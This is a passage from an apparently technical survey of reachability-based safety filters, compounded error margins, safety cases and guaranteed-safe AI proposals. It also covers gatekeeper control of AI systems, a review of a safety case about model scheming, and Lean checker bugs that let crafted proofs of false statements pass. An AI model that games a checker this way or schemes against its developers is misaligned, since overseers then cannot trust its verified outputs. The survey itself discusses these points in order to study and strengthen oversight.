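A further theorem covers errors in the model. Suppose that r is at most −ε everywhere under the assumed dynamics, and that using the true dynamics changes the term max min ∇V · f by at most ε. Then the learned V is still no higher than the true system's V. For the vehicle, brakes that deliver 3.5 m/s² instead of 4 change this term by 0.5 × v/3, which is 0.5 m/s at 3 m/s. The margin would then have to be 0.5 m/s, which could increase the required gap by up to 0.5 m over the one second of braking, although an increase of 0.3 m is enough. At the same speed, a margin of 0.02 m/s covers brakes that are weaker by only 0.02 m/s².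 Using the theorem requires a known limit on the model error, which has to come from measurements of the real machine.

The experiments count collisions when each network is used as a least-restrictive filter, with 400 starting states for each of several training runs. For the two-aircraft chase, the starting states were chosen from those that a grid solution had classified as safe. The pursuer either always turned towards the other aircraft or followed a learned worst-case strategy. No grid solution exists for the three cars or the quadrotor, so a collision may have been unavoidable from some starting states.

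| System | Starting states | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, 3 variables, simple pursuer | Verified safe | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Two aircraft, 3 variables, learned pursuer | Verified safe | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Two aircraft, 6 variables, simple pursuer | Verified safe | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Two aircraft, 6 variables, learned pursuer | Verified safe | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
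| Three cars, 9 variables | Not verified | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor, 13 variables | Not verified | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

A filter that used the exact V and acted continuously would have no collisions in the first four rows. The six-variable chase is the same game as the three-variable one, but described by both aircraft's positions and headings instead of their relative position and heading. ConDR still allowed collisions in 7.8% of the six-variable runs against the learned pursuer. The collision rate can be much higher than the error rate over the whole state space. In DeepReach's first result, the network classified only 0.22% of the unsafe states as safe, but 4.6% of the runs ended in a collision. One likely reason is that the filter keeps bringing the aircraft to the boundary of the safe set, where the errors are.

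ConDR achieved its results without intervening much more often than DeepReach. In the three-variable chase with the simple pursuer, ConDR intervened in 5.5% of time steps and DeepReach in 5.4%. Raising the level at which the filter acts can also make DeepReach collision-free there, but DeepReach then intervenes 60% to 80% more often than ConDR.

To apply the shift rule to systems without a known answer, the researchers sampled 200,000 states and times and set δ to roughly the 99th percentile of the violations. With 99.9% confidence, the violation is below δ on 99% of the domain. For the quadrotor, δ was 0.158 with ConDR and 0.231 with DeepReach. But the rule requires the violation to stay below δ everywhere, and the sample doesn't bound it on the remaining 1%. If the quadrotor's path crosses that part, V can fall faster than δ, so the shifted set is an estimate and not a certificate, as the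 paper acknowledges.

Jang and Xiao also train V to err on the safe side, using one network that handles changing obstacles. On a ten-variable quadrotor, between 0.004% and 0.16% of simulated flights from states it classified as safe ended in a collision. With DeepReach networks trained separately for each scene, the range was 0.10% to 13.2%. Because of this caution, their network recognised only 79% of a reference set of safe states among dense obstacles. They claim no formal guarantee, because they train the network to meet the condition on r and check it only by testing.

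### Exact checks of small networks

A certificate can guarantee safety even if it is far from the true V, as long as its safe set excludes every failure and some controller can always keep the system inside. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) checks these two properties directly. It fixes a backup controller, then uses an optimisation program to search exhaustively for a state in the set that is a failure, or from which the backup controller would take the system out of the set at the next time step. The search can be exact because the networks' units are linear on either side of a switching point.

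The certificates have two layers of 32 units, and the systems have two to six state variables. The final check took an average of 2.6 seconds for a pendulum and 70 seconds for a six-variable robot arm. Training and checking together took about half an hour for the arm. The certified sets can be much smaller than necessary. Of the states that the backup controller can keep safe, they contained 97% for the pendulum, 70% for the arm and 45% for a pole balanced on a cart.

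Even an exact check applies only to the network as a mathematical function. A deployed network can behave differently because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that passed every verifier they tested but behaved differently when deployed.

The proof by Clement and colleagues also assumes that a second network exactly imitates the dynamics under the backup controller at every state in the safe set. They train this network because their checker works only on networks. They suggest that an extra margin could absorb any error in the imitation, but the proof doesn't include one. The model also leaves out disturbances, and for their one-tenth-scale race car it treats the free space on each side as constant. The real car still got past six obstacles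 on a track not used in producing the certificate.

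## Adding the conditions together

The sections on the system model, the disturbance bound, knowing the state and acting in time, and the accuracy of the computed safe set each considered a violation of one condition and assumed the others held perfectly. A real vehicle can have all these errors at once, and it then needs a larger gap than the separate margins suggest.

### One stop with every error

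Suppose the vehicle's speed reading is again 3 m/s. The disturbance can now reach 1.5 m/s² instead of 1, the brakes take 0.1 s to respond, and the filter checks the state every 0.05 s. The readings can be off by 0.05 m and 0.1 m/s, and the computed V can be 0.05 m too high. The designer knows all of these limits. To find the gap at which the filter must step in, assume that it lets the controller continue at one check, and follow the vehicle to a stop:

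1. The true speed may be 3.1 m/s.
2. Until the next check, the throttle and the disturbance together add up to 5.5 m/s². The vehicle covers 3.1 × 0.05 + ½ × 5.5 × 0.05² = 0.162 m and reaches 3.375 m/s.
3. The filter now commands full braking, but for 0.1 s only the disturbance acts. The vehicle covers 3.375 × 0.1 + ½ × 1.5 × 0.1² = 0.345 m and reaches 3.525 m/s.
4. The brakes then slow it at 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 m/s², and it stops after 3.525²/(2 × 2.5) = 2.485 m.

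The total is 2.99 m. The true gap may be 0.05 m shorter than the reading, and the error in V adds another 0.05 m, so the filter must step in when the measured gap is about 3.09 m.

The table compares this with the margins calculated one at a time. The last column gives the extra gap each error requires when the errors in the rows above are also present.

| Error | Margin on its own | Margin on top of the rows above |
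|---|---|---|
| Disturbance up to 1.5 m/s² | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Brake lag of 0.1 s | 0.41 m | 0.49 m |
| Checks every 0.05 s | 0.42 m | 0.55 m |
| Errors in the readings | 0.15 m | 0.20 m |
| Error in the computed V | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| Gap needed, including the original 1.5 m | 2.83 m | 3.09 m |

A designer who adds up the separate margins gets 2.83 m, and the vehicle can still hit the wall at about 1.15 m/s, even though each margin is correct for its own problem. With no margins, the filter doesn't intervene until 1.5 m from the wall, and the vehicle can hit it at 2.8 m/s.

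The errors compound because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, and three of them raise the speed before the brakes act. The speed error adds 0.1 m/s, the wait for the next check adds 0.275 m/s, and the lag adds 0.15 m/s. Each separate calculation starts from 3 m/s and leaves out the speed that the other errors add. It also assumes a net deceleration of 3 m/s², while the stronger disturbance leaves only 2.5 m/s². Only the gap error and the error in V add exactly, because they are distances. At 20 m/s, the sum of the separate margins is 1.3 m too small.

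The last column gives the right total because each margin accounts for the earlier ones. The general remedy is to put every error into one game and compute a single V, but this adds state variables, and a grid solver can handle only about six.

The larger gap also reduces performance. With no disturbance and exact readings, a vehicle that starts braking at 3.09 m stops about 1.7 m short of the wall.

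### Combining probabilities

The calculation treats all five limits as certain, but a designer may be only 99% sure of each. By the union bound, the chance that at least one fails is then at most 5 × 1% = 5%, so all five hold with a probability of at least 95%. This bound doesn't assume that the failures are independent, and the probability is exactly 95% in the worst case, where no two failures ever happen together. If the failures were independent, it would be 0.99⁵ ≈ 95.1%, which is only slightly higher.

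A single condition can consist of many that must all hold, as the disturbance bound did when it had to hold at every state. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, give the example of a state estimate with 13 variables. If each variable has an independent 95% interval, all 13 intervals contain the true values only 51% of the time. For 95% coverage of the whole state without assuming independence, each interval has to extend 2.89 standard deviations either side of the estimate instead of 1.96.

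Risk adds up over time in the same way. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, whatever happened before. The chance that it is right for all n steps is then at least (1 − e)ⁿ. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula for proofs that rely on a world model. At 20 steps per second, one minute is 1,200 steps, so the lower bound for a minute is 30% if e is 0.001 and 99.9% if e is one in a million. With the smaller e, the bound falls to 93% for an hour and 56% for an eight-hour day.

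To reach 99% over eight hours, e has to be about 1.7 in a hundred million. Testing would take about 100 days of error-free driving to show this with 95% confidence, even if every step counted as an independent test. If e is an average over all steps and errors become more likely after earlier ones, the formula doesn't apply. The union bound then gives a lower bound of 1 − ne, which for e = 0.001 is below zero after a minute.

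These figures are lower bounds. A model that is wrong for one step may do no harm, and wrong steps may come in a single burst instead of spread over the day. But a designer who has only a per-step figure can't assume either.

A better approach is to look for evidence that covers a whole run. Wan and colleagues bound the chance of a violation by

Γ + Σ εₜ + η.

Γ is the chance that the true state ever leaves the range the estimator allows for it. At each step t, εₜ is the chance that the filter's check accepts an action that isn't safe for every state in that range. η is the chance that the certificate computed beforehand is wrong. If the check is a fixed calculation with no random sampling, every εₜ is zero. If Γ and η are each 1%, the bound for the whole run is then 2%. However, a 1% bound on the chance of estimator failure is harder to justify over a long run than for a single step.

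### Dependencies that break the sum

The union bound allows for any overlap between failures, but it assumes that each 99% is correct. Suppose engineers measured the braking, the disturbance and the sensor errors in one dry week on one test track. If that week was unrepresentative, all of their figures may be wrong together. A 10% chance of this lowers the assurance from 95% to 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%, and more measurements from the same week wouldn't raise it. Similarly, if engineers choose a threshold because it performs well on some data, its error rate on that data will look lower than it really is.

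Evidence for one condition can also depend on another. For example, if the vehicle predicts its speed between readings, a disturbance of 1.5 m/s² instead of 1 m/s² can raise the speed error from 0.1 to 0.15 m/s and the required gap from 3.09 to 3.17 m. The union bound still works if each percentage is the chance that a condition holds given that the conditions it relies on hold.

The controller can also invalidate the sum. Wan and colleagues consider a filter that tests each proposed action separately and wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe ones. If the controller keeps proposing unsafe actions until one passes, and the errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is 40% within ten proposals and 92% within fifty. This doesn't require a malicious controller, because planners and language models normally retry after a rejection. Wan and colleagues prove that a limit on unsafe actions holds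 for every possible controller only if the filter limits the chance that its set of acceptable actions contains any unsafe one. The vehicle's filter avoids this problem because it checks the state, not the proposal, and brakes at V = 0 however many alternatives the controller offers.

Independence matters most for backups. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail at a rate of 1/n and their failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of 1/n². Two independent sensors that each fail 1% of the time would both fail 0.01% of the time. If fog blinds both, they could fail together as much as 1% of the time. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore recommends that layers of protection use partially independent evidence.

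### Evidence, warning signs and fallbacks

Designers can't support all seven conditions equally well. The table lists the evidence that can support each condition and what the machine can do when that condition fails.

| Condition | Evidence | Sign of a violation at run time | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is right | Measured for its numbers, assumed for its form | Acceleration differs from the prediction | Apply the safe control early, then recompute V |
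| The disturbance stays in its bound | Measured in past conditions, assumed for new ones | Unexplained acceleration near or beyond the bound | Apply the safe control early and leave the region |
| The state is known | Measured against a better sensor, or proved from a model of the errors | Sensors disagree, or readings stray from predictions | Slow down and widen the margin |
| The filter acts in time | Measured, or proved for simple code on known hardware | A clock shows a missed update | A separate timer applies the brakes |
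| V is correct | Proved for small systems, measured on random states for large ones | V falls while the safe control is on | Step in at a higher V |
| The failure set is complete | Assumed, after people review it | Often none before the accident | None on board |
| The start is safe | Proved from V, if the other conditions hold | V is below zero at the start | Don't set off |

A guarantee can be empty when designers assume its premises instead of verifying them. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) argues that many guarantees for control barrier functions reduce in this way to a deliberately useless theorem, which states that a system is safe if there is a controller that keeps it safe.

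Several signs in the table look alike. If V falls during full braking, the cause could be weak brakes, a strong push, a bad speed reading or an error in V. The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* can't tell such causes apart, because it tests only whether the certificate's value drifts the wrong way on average. An alarm shows that the certificate has lost support, but not which condition failed or whether a crash is coming. Alarms can still be useful. In the paper's experiments, fewer runs became unsafe when such monitors were linked to a preset intervention on a learned policy that turns images and instructions into robot actions. The monitoring took 0.43 ms per step.

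*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) uses a separate monitor for each condition and combines their confidences. The method was tested on a car that had to climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that had to follow a pipeline. Each had one monitor for the assumptions about its state and another for whether recent observations fitted the model. The simplest way to combine the two confidences is to multiply them, which is exact if the conditions are independent and the monitors accurate.

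For the car, the product was off from the actual rate of safe runs by 13 percentage points on average, while the two monitors alone were off by 29 and 24 points. For the underwater vehicle, the product was off by 11 points, no better than the best single monitor. In both cases, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 points in its worst range. A combined confidence can therefore be a reasonable trigger for the fallback, but these results don't support using it as a guarantee.

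A trigger also needs a fallback to switch to. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a simple, verified controller takes over when continued reliance on the learned one is no longer justified. This controller only has to keep the system safe, and for the vehicle it applies full braking. But nearly every fallback in the table relies on the brakes, so a brake fault can both violate the model condition and disable the response to violations of the other conditions.

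Testing the complete machine is the most direct way to find such interactions. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put a safety filter on a modified F-16 and had pilots deliberately try to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration. The filter kept the aircraft within its limits in all fourteen scenarios, over five flights. This is good evidence that the parts work together under those conditions, but a filter that failed in 19% of such scenarios would still pass fourteen in a row about one time in twenty. The theorem behind the filter also assumes that the backup manoeuvre keeps the aircraft inside a small safe set.

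### Declaring where the guarantee applies

These percentages all depend on where the machine operates. Brakes that deliver 4 m/s² on 99% of journeys may never deliver it on ice. Engineers therefore declare an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which the system must work safely. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) calls this domain a social contract between the operator, the public and policymakers.

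Their own example is a reachability-based filter that helps people drive in a racing simulator. The domain is one car model on the Silverstone circuit, in ideal weather at 26°C with no wind. Traction control is on, and tyre wear and fuel use are off. Failure means leaving the track or touching another car.

Most of these entries support a condition of the guarantee. Without wind there is one less disturbance to bound, and without tyre wear the model of the car's grip stays accurate for the whole session. The researchers rely on tests because their V is a neural network without a formal guarantee. The domain doesn't prove the filter correct, but a user can see from it that the tests don't cover a wet track.

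For the vehicle and the wall, a domain might be dry, level roads, speeds up to 20 m/s and no obstacle except the wall. A narrower domain makes the conditions easier to justify but the vehicle less useful. The vehicle also has to detect that it is about to leave the domain and stop before it does. Some changes are hard to detect. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a self-driving car's good record over a million miles can stop being valid if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

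### Recording the chain in a safety case

Engineers record such reasoning in a safety case, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Many use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a top claim into smaller claims until evidence supports each one. The paper notes that the notation presents an argument but doesn't itself provide assurance, and that people sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

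Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, built such a case for SimLingo, a neural network that drives from camera images and accepts instructions in ordinary language. They began with a hazard analysis, listing the system's tasks and nine driving situations, such as overtaking, reversing and crossing an intersection. For each situation they asked what a dangerous instruction could cause. From the answers they derived claims that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones, then looked for evidence in the system's documentation. The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe. They attached context boxes to it, specifying that SimLingo runs in the CARLA driving simulator, uses a camera as its sensor, and meets vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly.

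Those boxes are the declared domain, and they greatly limit the top claim. A case whose context is a simulator doesn't support any claim about a public road. Random pedestrians are also a weaker test than the worst case in the filter's game, because they seldom step out at the worst possible moment.

The top claim of a safety case for the vehicle would be that it never touches the wall within its domain. The theorem would link that claim to seven smaller ones, one for each condition, supported by the evidence in the table. But giving each condition its own branch could lead someone to add up the separate margins by mistake. Even if every branch were correct and had its own test report and margin, the vehicle could still hit the wall at 1.15 m/s. The safety case therefore also needs a claim that the 3.09 m covers all the errors acting together, supported by the combined calculation.

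The safety case also needs upkeep. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against its developers' wishes. It criticises the argument for setting no quantitative targets for reducing risk, and warns that a safety case "degrades silently" as the system and its surroundings change unless there is a defined way to keep it valid. For the vehicle, the warning signs in the table can trigger a review of the case, as can events the filter can't sense, such as new tyres or a software update. If worn brake pads reduce full braking from 4 to 3.5 m/s², the gap needed with all the other errors included rises from 3.09 m to 3.71 m.

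## How guaranteed-safe AI proposals match the parts of a filter

The safety case for the vehicle ties one theorem to seven conditions on a real machine. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI systems to supply the same kind of argument. Their 2024 position paper, whose seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gives the common name "guaranteed safe AI" to several lines of research that were already converging.

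Guaranteed-safe AI proposals start from the limits of testing. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Bridge builders once had a similar problem. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but once engineers had a better theory of structures, fewer than 0.4% failed per decade.

### The definition

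A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee, which three components produce together. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world, the specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues add three criteria:

1. The specification expresses society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by deliberating together.
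2. The verifier supplies a quantitative guarantee. This can be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that approaches the right answer as the computation continues.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, errs towards including too much.

An appendix makes this formal. A policy is a rule that picks the next action, possibly at random, from everything the system has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state:

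m: S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S)).

S, A and O are the sets of states, actions and observations. Δ stands for probability distributions, and 𝒫 for sets of them. The specification scores each pair of a policy and a world model between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that score, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

### Matching the parts

The vehicle and its filter fit this definition as follows.

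| Filter | Framework |
|---|---|
| Dynamics model and disturbance bound | World model (the next state) |
| Limits on sensor errors | World model (the next observation) |
| Nominal controller, state estimator and override together | Policy |
| Failure set and starting states | Specification |
| Solver for V and the check on its output | Verifier |

The disturbance bound corresponds exactly to what Dalrymple and colleagues call nondeterminism in the world model. Suppose the vehicle is 10 m from the wall, moving toward it at 3 m/s, and coasts for 0.1 s. The disturbance can be anything from −1 to 1 m/s², so the speed ends up between 2.9 and 3.1 m/s and the gap between 9.695 and 9.705 m. The world model returns all these outcomes without assigning them probabilities, and Dalrymple and colleagues require the verifier to check the specification for every one. The min over disturbances in the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs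 inequality likewise covers every disturbance within the bound.

The world model in these proposals can also limit how likely a failure is, which a disturbance bound can't do. If the brakes fail outright on at most one trip in 100,000, the world model can include every probability distribution that respects this limit, and the verifier can then report that the failure adds at most 0.001 percentage points to the chance of a crash on each trip. A disturbance bound has to either include the failure, which leaves no safe state, or ignore it.

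Sensor errors belong to the world model because it returns observations as well as states. With errors of up to 0.05 m, the gap reading after 0.1 s of coasting can range from 9.645 to 9.755 m. The program that turns readings into a state estimate belongs to the policy, so the verifier must work out how large the estimate's error can be.

The definition also uses discrete time steps, while the vehicle moves continuously. The state must therefore include the smallest gap reached during each step, so that the verifier doesn't miss a collision between two checks.

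For the vehicle, the specification gives a policy a score of 1 if the gap stays at zero or more under every allowed disturbance, and 0 otherwise. The definition doesn't include a starting state, so the specification has to fix one. The safe set is the set of starting states from which some policy scores 1.

A reachability theorem covers every nominal controller at once, while the definition involves scoring one policy at a time. A designer can remove this difference by treating the controller's proposals as nondeterministic too, so that the verifier has to check the filter against all of them. This fits the framework because Dalrymple and colleagues don't restrict how developers build the AI system. They accept an uninterpretable network if the verifier can establish that its outputs meet the specification.

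### Overrides and gatekeepers

The filter's override resembles the "gatekeeper" in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder. The gatekeeper is an AI system that understands the consequences of another AI's actions and keeps it within agreed limits. The other AI must supply a proof certificate for the gatekeeper to check. If verification fails, a backup policy takes over, which may do the task less well but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations.

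When V is zero or more, full braking is still enough to avoid the wall, so the filter can safely reject any other action. A gatekeeper doesn't automatically have such a fallback, and can safely reject an action only if the system can do without that action. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car, and they ask for a trustworthy backup that brings the system to a safe state.

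They also suggest approving an AI system for a limited time and verifying it again before renewal, because a shorter period is easier to verify. But a V computed over too short a period can accept states from which the vehicle is no longer guaranteed to stop, so the verifier also has to show that the system ends each period in a state from which the backup still works.

In their sketch of a self-driving car, the backup system has its own, weaker assumptions and a smaller core specification. The vehicle's filter lacks this separation because its fallback, full braking, depends on the same 4 m/s² used to compute V.

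### How much a world model has to cover

The third criterion requires far more than a filter's dynamics model provides. The vehicle's failure set is "gap below zero", so its model only has to predict the gap and the speed. A specification that nobody gets hurt would also require modelling the lorry behind, the people at the roadside and the forces on the passengers' necks. Adding the lorry's gap and speed takes the state from two variables to four, and grid solvers can handle only about six. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model needn't describe the whole world, since the detail it needs depends on the specification. However, a specification as broad as "nobody gets hurt" still requires a broad model.

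They expect that many world models will have to include human behaviour, and propose treating it as nondeterministic, with a set of possible behaviours for each person. Suppose the model allows a pedestrian at the kerb ahead to step out at any moment. To be sure of stopping, the vehicle has to stay below √(6s) m/s when it is s metres away. That is 3 m/s at 1.5 m and about 0.8 m/s at 0.1 m, so the vehicle never gets past. If the designer assumes that nobody steps out in front of a car less than 2 m away, the vehicle can pass at nearly 3.5 m/s. This assumption is a disturbance bound on people, with the same trade-off between safety and usefulness as the bound on wind or slopes.

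Erring towards too much means enlarging the set of outcomes that the model allows. Assuming that a car has less grip than it does replaces that set with a different one, which may leave out what the car really does. That is why underestimating grip also sent simulated cars off the track in Sahin and colleagues' experiments. A range of grips that contains the true one does satisfy the criterion.

The first criterion has no counterpart in the filter's theorem, which holds for whatever failure set the designer writes down. This hardly matters when the failure is hitting a wall, but when a system affects many people, somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues say one benefit of their approach is that outsiders can read and dispute a written specification.

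### Testing the levels

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank the ways of building each component by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. Their ranking for world models runs from Level 0 to Level 5.

| Level | World model | Nearest counterpart for a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data carry the assumptions | A learned controller without a filter |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A filter inside a learned world model |
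| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models they trust | None |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that experts have audited in full | The vehicle's two equations and its disturbance bound |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physics | None |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | A game in which the disturbance alone decides the next state |

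They put models that engineers write by hand at Level 4 or 5, and give controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars as examples. That seems too high by their own descriptions of the levels.

Level 5 has no world model. The filter's closest equivalent is the model that Hsu and colleagues mention, which fits every system and has an empty safe set. A Level 5 guarantee can cover only a property of the controller itself, such as "never commands throttle when the gap reading is below 1.5 m". Dalrymple and colleagues likewise say that, without a world model, a verifier can only check how outputs relate to inputs.

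Level 4 requires a sound abstraction, meaning that the simple model allows every behaviour the detailed physics allows. For the vehicle, someone would have to prove from physics that the true acceleration always stays within 1 m/s² of the commanded one, which would turn the filter's first two conditions into a theorem. The proof would need a physical model of the brake pads, the tyres and the road, and even then the wear on the pads can't be derived from physics. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect theory of the dynamics wouldn't be enough, because safety also depends on initial conditions that people have to infer from observations.

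That leaves Level 3, where an expert can audit two equations and a bound in a few minutes. But the audit relies on judgement and measurement, and it does not prove anything about the road.

The quadrotor that Fisac and colleagues flew is harder to classify. Its equation of motion is Level 3, since people wrote it down and measured its parameters. Its disturbance bound came from a statistical model fitted to 20 seconds of flight data. Anyone can inspect the model's measurements, kernel and interval at each state, and if an expert does so, Level 3 is still fair. But the quadrotor computed the bound in flight and relied on it before anyone had audited it, so on a strict reading the model falls below Level 3.

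The flight's earlier update, which produced an overly permissive safe set, gets the same level because it used the same procedure. The levels rank approaches on the assumption that they succeed. Whether a particular model has succeeded is a separate question, which the filter's conditions address directly.

The verifier scale runs from 0 to 10, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need Level 8 or above. The methods for computing V spread across most of it:

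- The hand proof for the vehicle is Level 10, which requires a proof short enough for people to read and check.
- The solver-based proofs of Solanki and colleagues are Level 9, which requires a sound bound on the probability of failure.
- The random simulations of Lin and Bansal come closest to Level 8, because a formula turns a finite number of runs into a limit on the unsafe share of the states.
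- An ordinary grid solver resembles Level 6, since its error vanishes as the grid gets finer but has no known limit on any particular grid.
- A neural network that nobody has tested after training is Level 0.

Level 8 is weaker for a filter than its place on the scale suggests, because a controller can keep steering the vehicle into the few states where V is wrong.

Specifications run from Level 0 to Level 7. The vehicle's failure set is at Level 3 because it is a hand-written rule for a limited property. A Level 7 specification would encode everything people might want in every context.

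### When AI systems write the proofs

In 2024 the verifier looked like a severe bottleneck. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees required highly specialised labour even for simple properties of software. They proposed training AI systems to do this work with access only to a theorem prover, and thought a full version might be feasible within some years.

In August 2026, AI agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of copies of its model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days in a language called Lean. Definitions, statements and proofs in Lean are precise enough for a small program, the kernel, to check every step. The proof has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last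 Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem.

The classification of finite simple groups came next, in October. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The work turned up 34 noteworthy places where the published argument needed repair. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel has checked every logical step.

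For filters, the same ability could turn a measured condition into a proved one. Solanki and colleagues could prove an error bound only for a network with 16 neurons, and a stronger prover might do so for much larger ones. It might also prove that the filter's code meets its deadlines on known hardware, but it can't prove that the brakes deliver 4 m/s².

#### Reading the statement

With a proof of 43 million lines, the human work shifts to checking the statement being proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, describes a short file that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem but lets the numbers be zero. This makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

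The statement of the classification is much longer with the definitions it depends on, which take up about 5,600 lines and include those of the 26 exceptional groups that belong to no infinite family. By mid-November, the blog's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. Some gaps are easier to spot. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

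Axiom's proof is good evidence that its statement was written correctly, because mistakes in a classification tend to make it false. If the definition of one group were wrong, the real group would be missing from the list, and no proof could exist. A safety theorem is much less protected against such mistakes. If an engineer enters a disturbance limit of 0.1 m/s² instead of 1 m/s², the theorem is still true and no harder to prove, but at 3 m/s the filter will brake at a gap of 1.15 m when the real vehicle needs 1.5 m.

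An error can also make the theorem vacuously true. If the engineer types the limits in the wrong order, the theorem covers every disturbance d with 1 ≤ d ≤ −1. No such number exists, so the theorem holds for every filter, including one that never brakes, and the kernel will accept a proof of it.

Proofs that are easy to produce can help find such mistakes. The engineer can ask the AI to prove the same statement for a vehicle without brakes, and if it succeeds, the statement is worthless. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar check for specifications, in which AI systems generate cases on which two candidate versions disagree. These checks catch errors that somebody has thought to test for, but not a disturbance bound that is too small for the road.

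Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI can turn a written proof into a valid Lean proof that doesn't match it. They give OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow as an example. The Lean proof still establishes its own formal statement, so a safety engineer doesn't need it to match the written proof, but does need to check that the formal specification matches the intended one. Bastounis and colleagues show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve for every case. That result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't stop people from getting one specification right.

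#### Trusting the checker

The kernel plays the same role for an AI prover that the filter plays for a nominal controller. Nobody has to trust the prover, however many attempts it makes, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs. This works only if the kernel is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues note that humans can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code, which is short enough to inspect closely.

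Even so, Lean's kernel had a serious bug in 2026. The release notes of Lean (2026) from 28 July describe how a malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, true or false. An independent checker, nanoda, didn't have this bug, but it had recently had a different one, and the person who found the kernel's bug showed that one proof could exploit both. Independent sensors seldom fail together by chance, but someone can deliberately design a proof to deceive both checkers.

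In September, Trail of Bits, the security company that published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), reported a second way to get a false proof, which exploits a bug outside Lean's kernel. When a program requests one byte of text at an extremely distant position, the answer in Lean's logic is empty, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Anything can be proved from that contradiction. The trick is detectable because Lean lists the assumptions behind each proof, and this list included an extra assumption that the compiler can be trusted. The Fermat proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and two external checkers accepted it. Lean's developers have fixed both bugs.

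The compiler bug resembles the mismatch that Szász and colleagues found in deployed neural networks, because in both cases the computer ran something other than what the proof covered.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, the best-funded attempt to build all three components, has changed course twice since late 2025, largely because AI progressed faster than its planners expected. Its web page lists a budget of £59m.

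Dalrymple's 2024 thesis set out three technical areas. The first would build a language for world models and specifications, along with a proof checker. The second would adapt frontier AI models to write world models, search for proofs and train controllers that a verifier can check. The third would apply the results to physical systems that software controls, such as electricity grids and supply chains. On the scales above, the machine-learning work aimed at Levels 2 to 4 for world models and mostly at Levels 7 to 9 for verification.

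The programme aimed to show, in at least one narrow domain, that an AI system with quantitative guarantees could beat existing practice. Dalrymple hoped this would create a scientific consensus that such systems were feasible. Governments and companies could then agree to use the most powerful AI only inside such systems until the world was safe from rogue AI. In the thesis's simplified model of that choice, cooperation is rational if making the world safe takes less than about 15 years and the guaranteed systems deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

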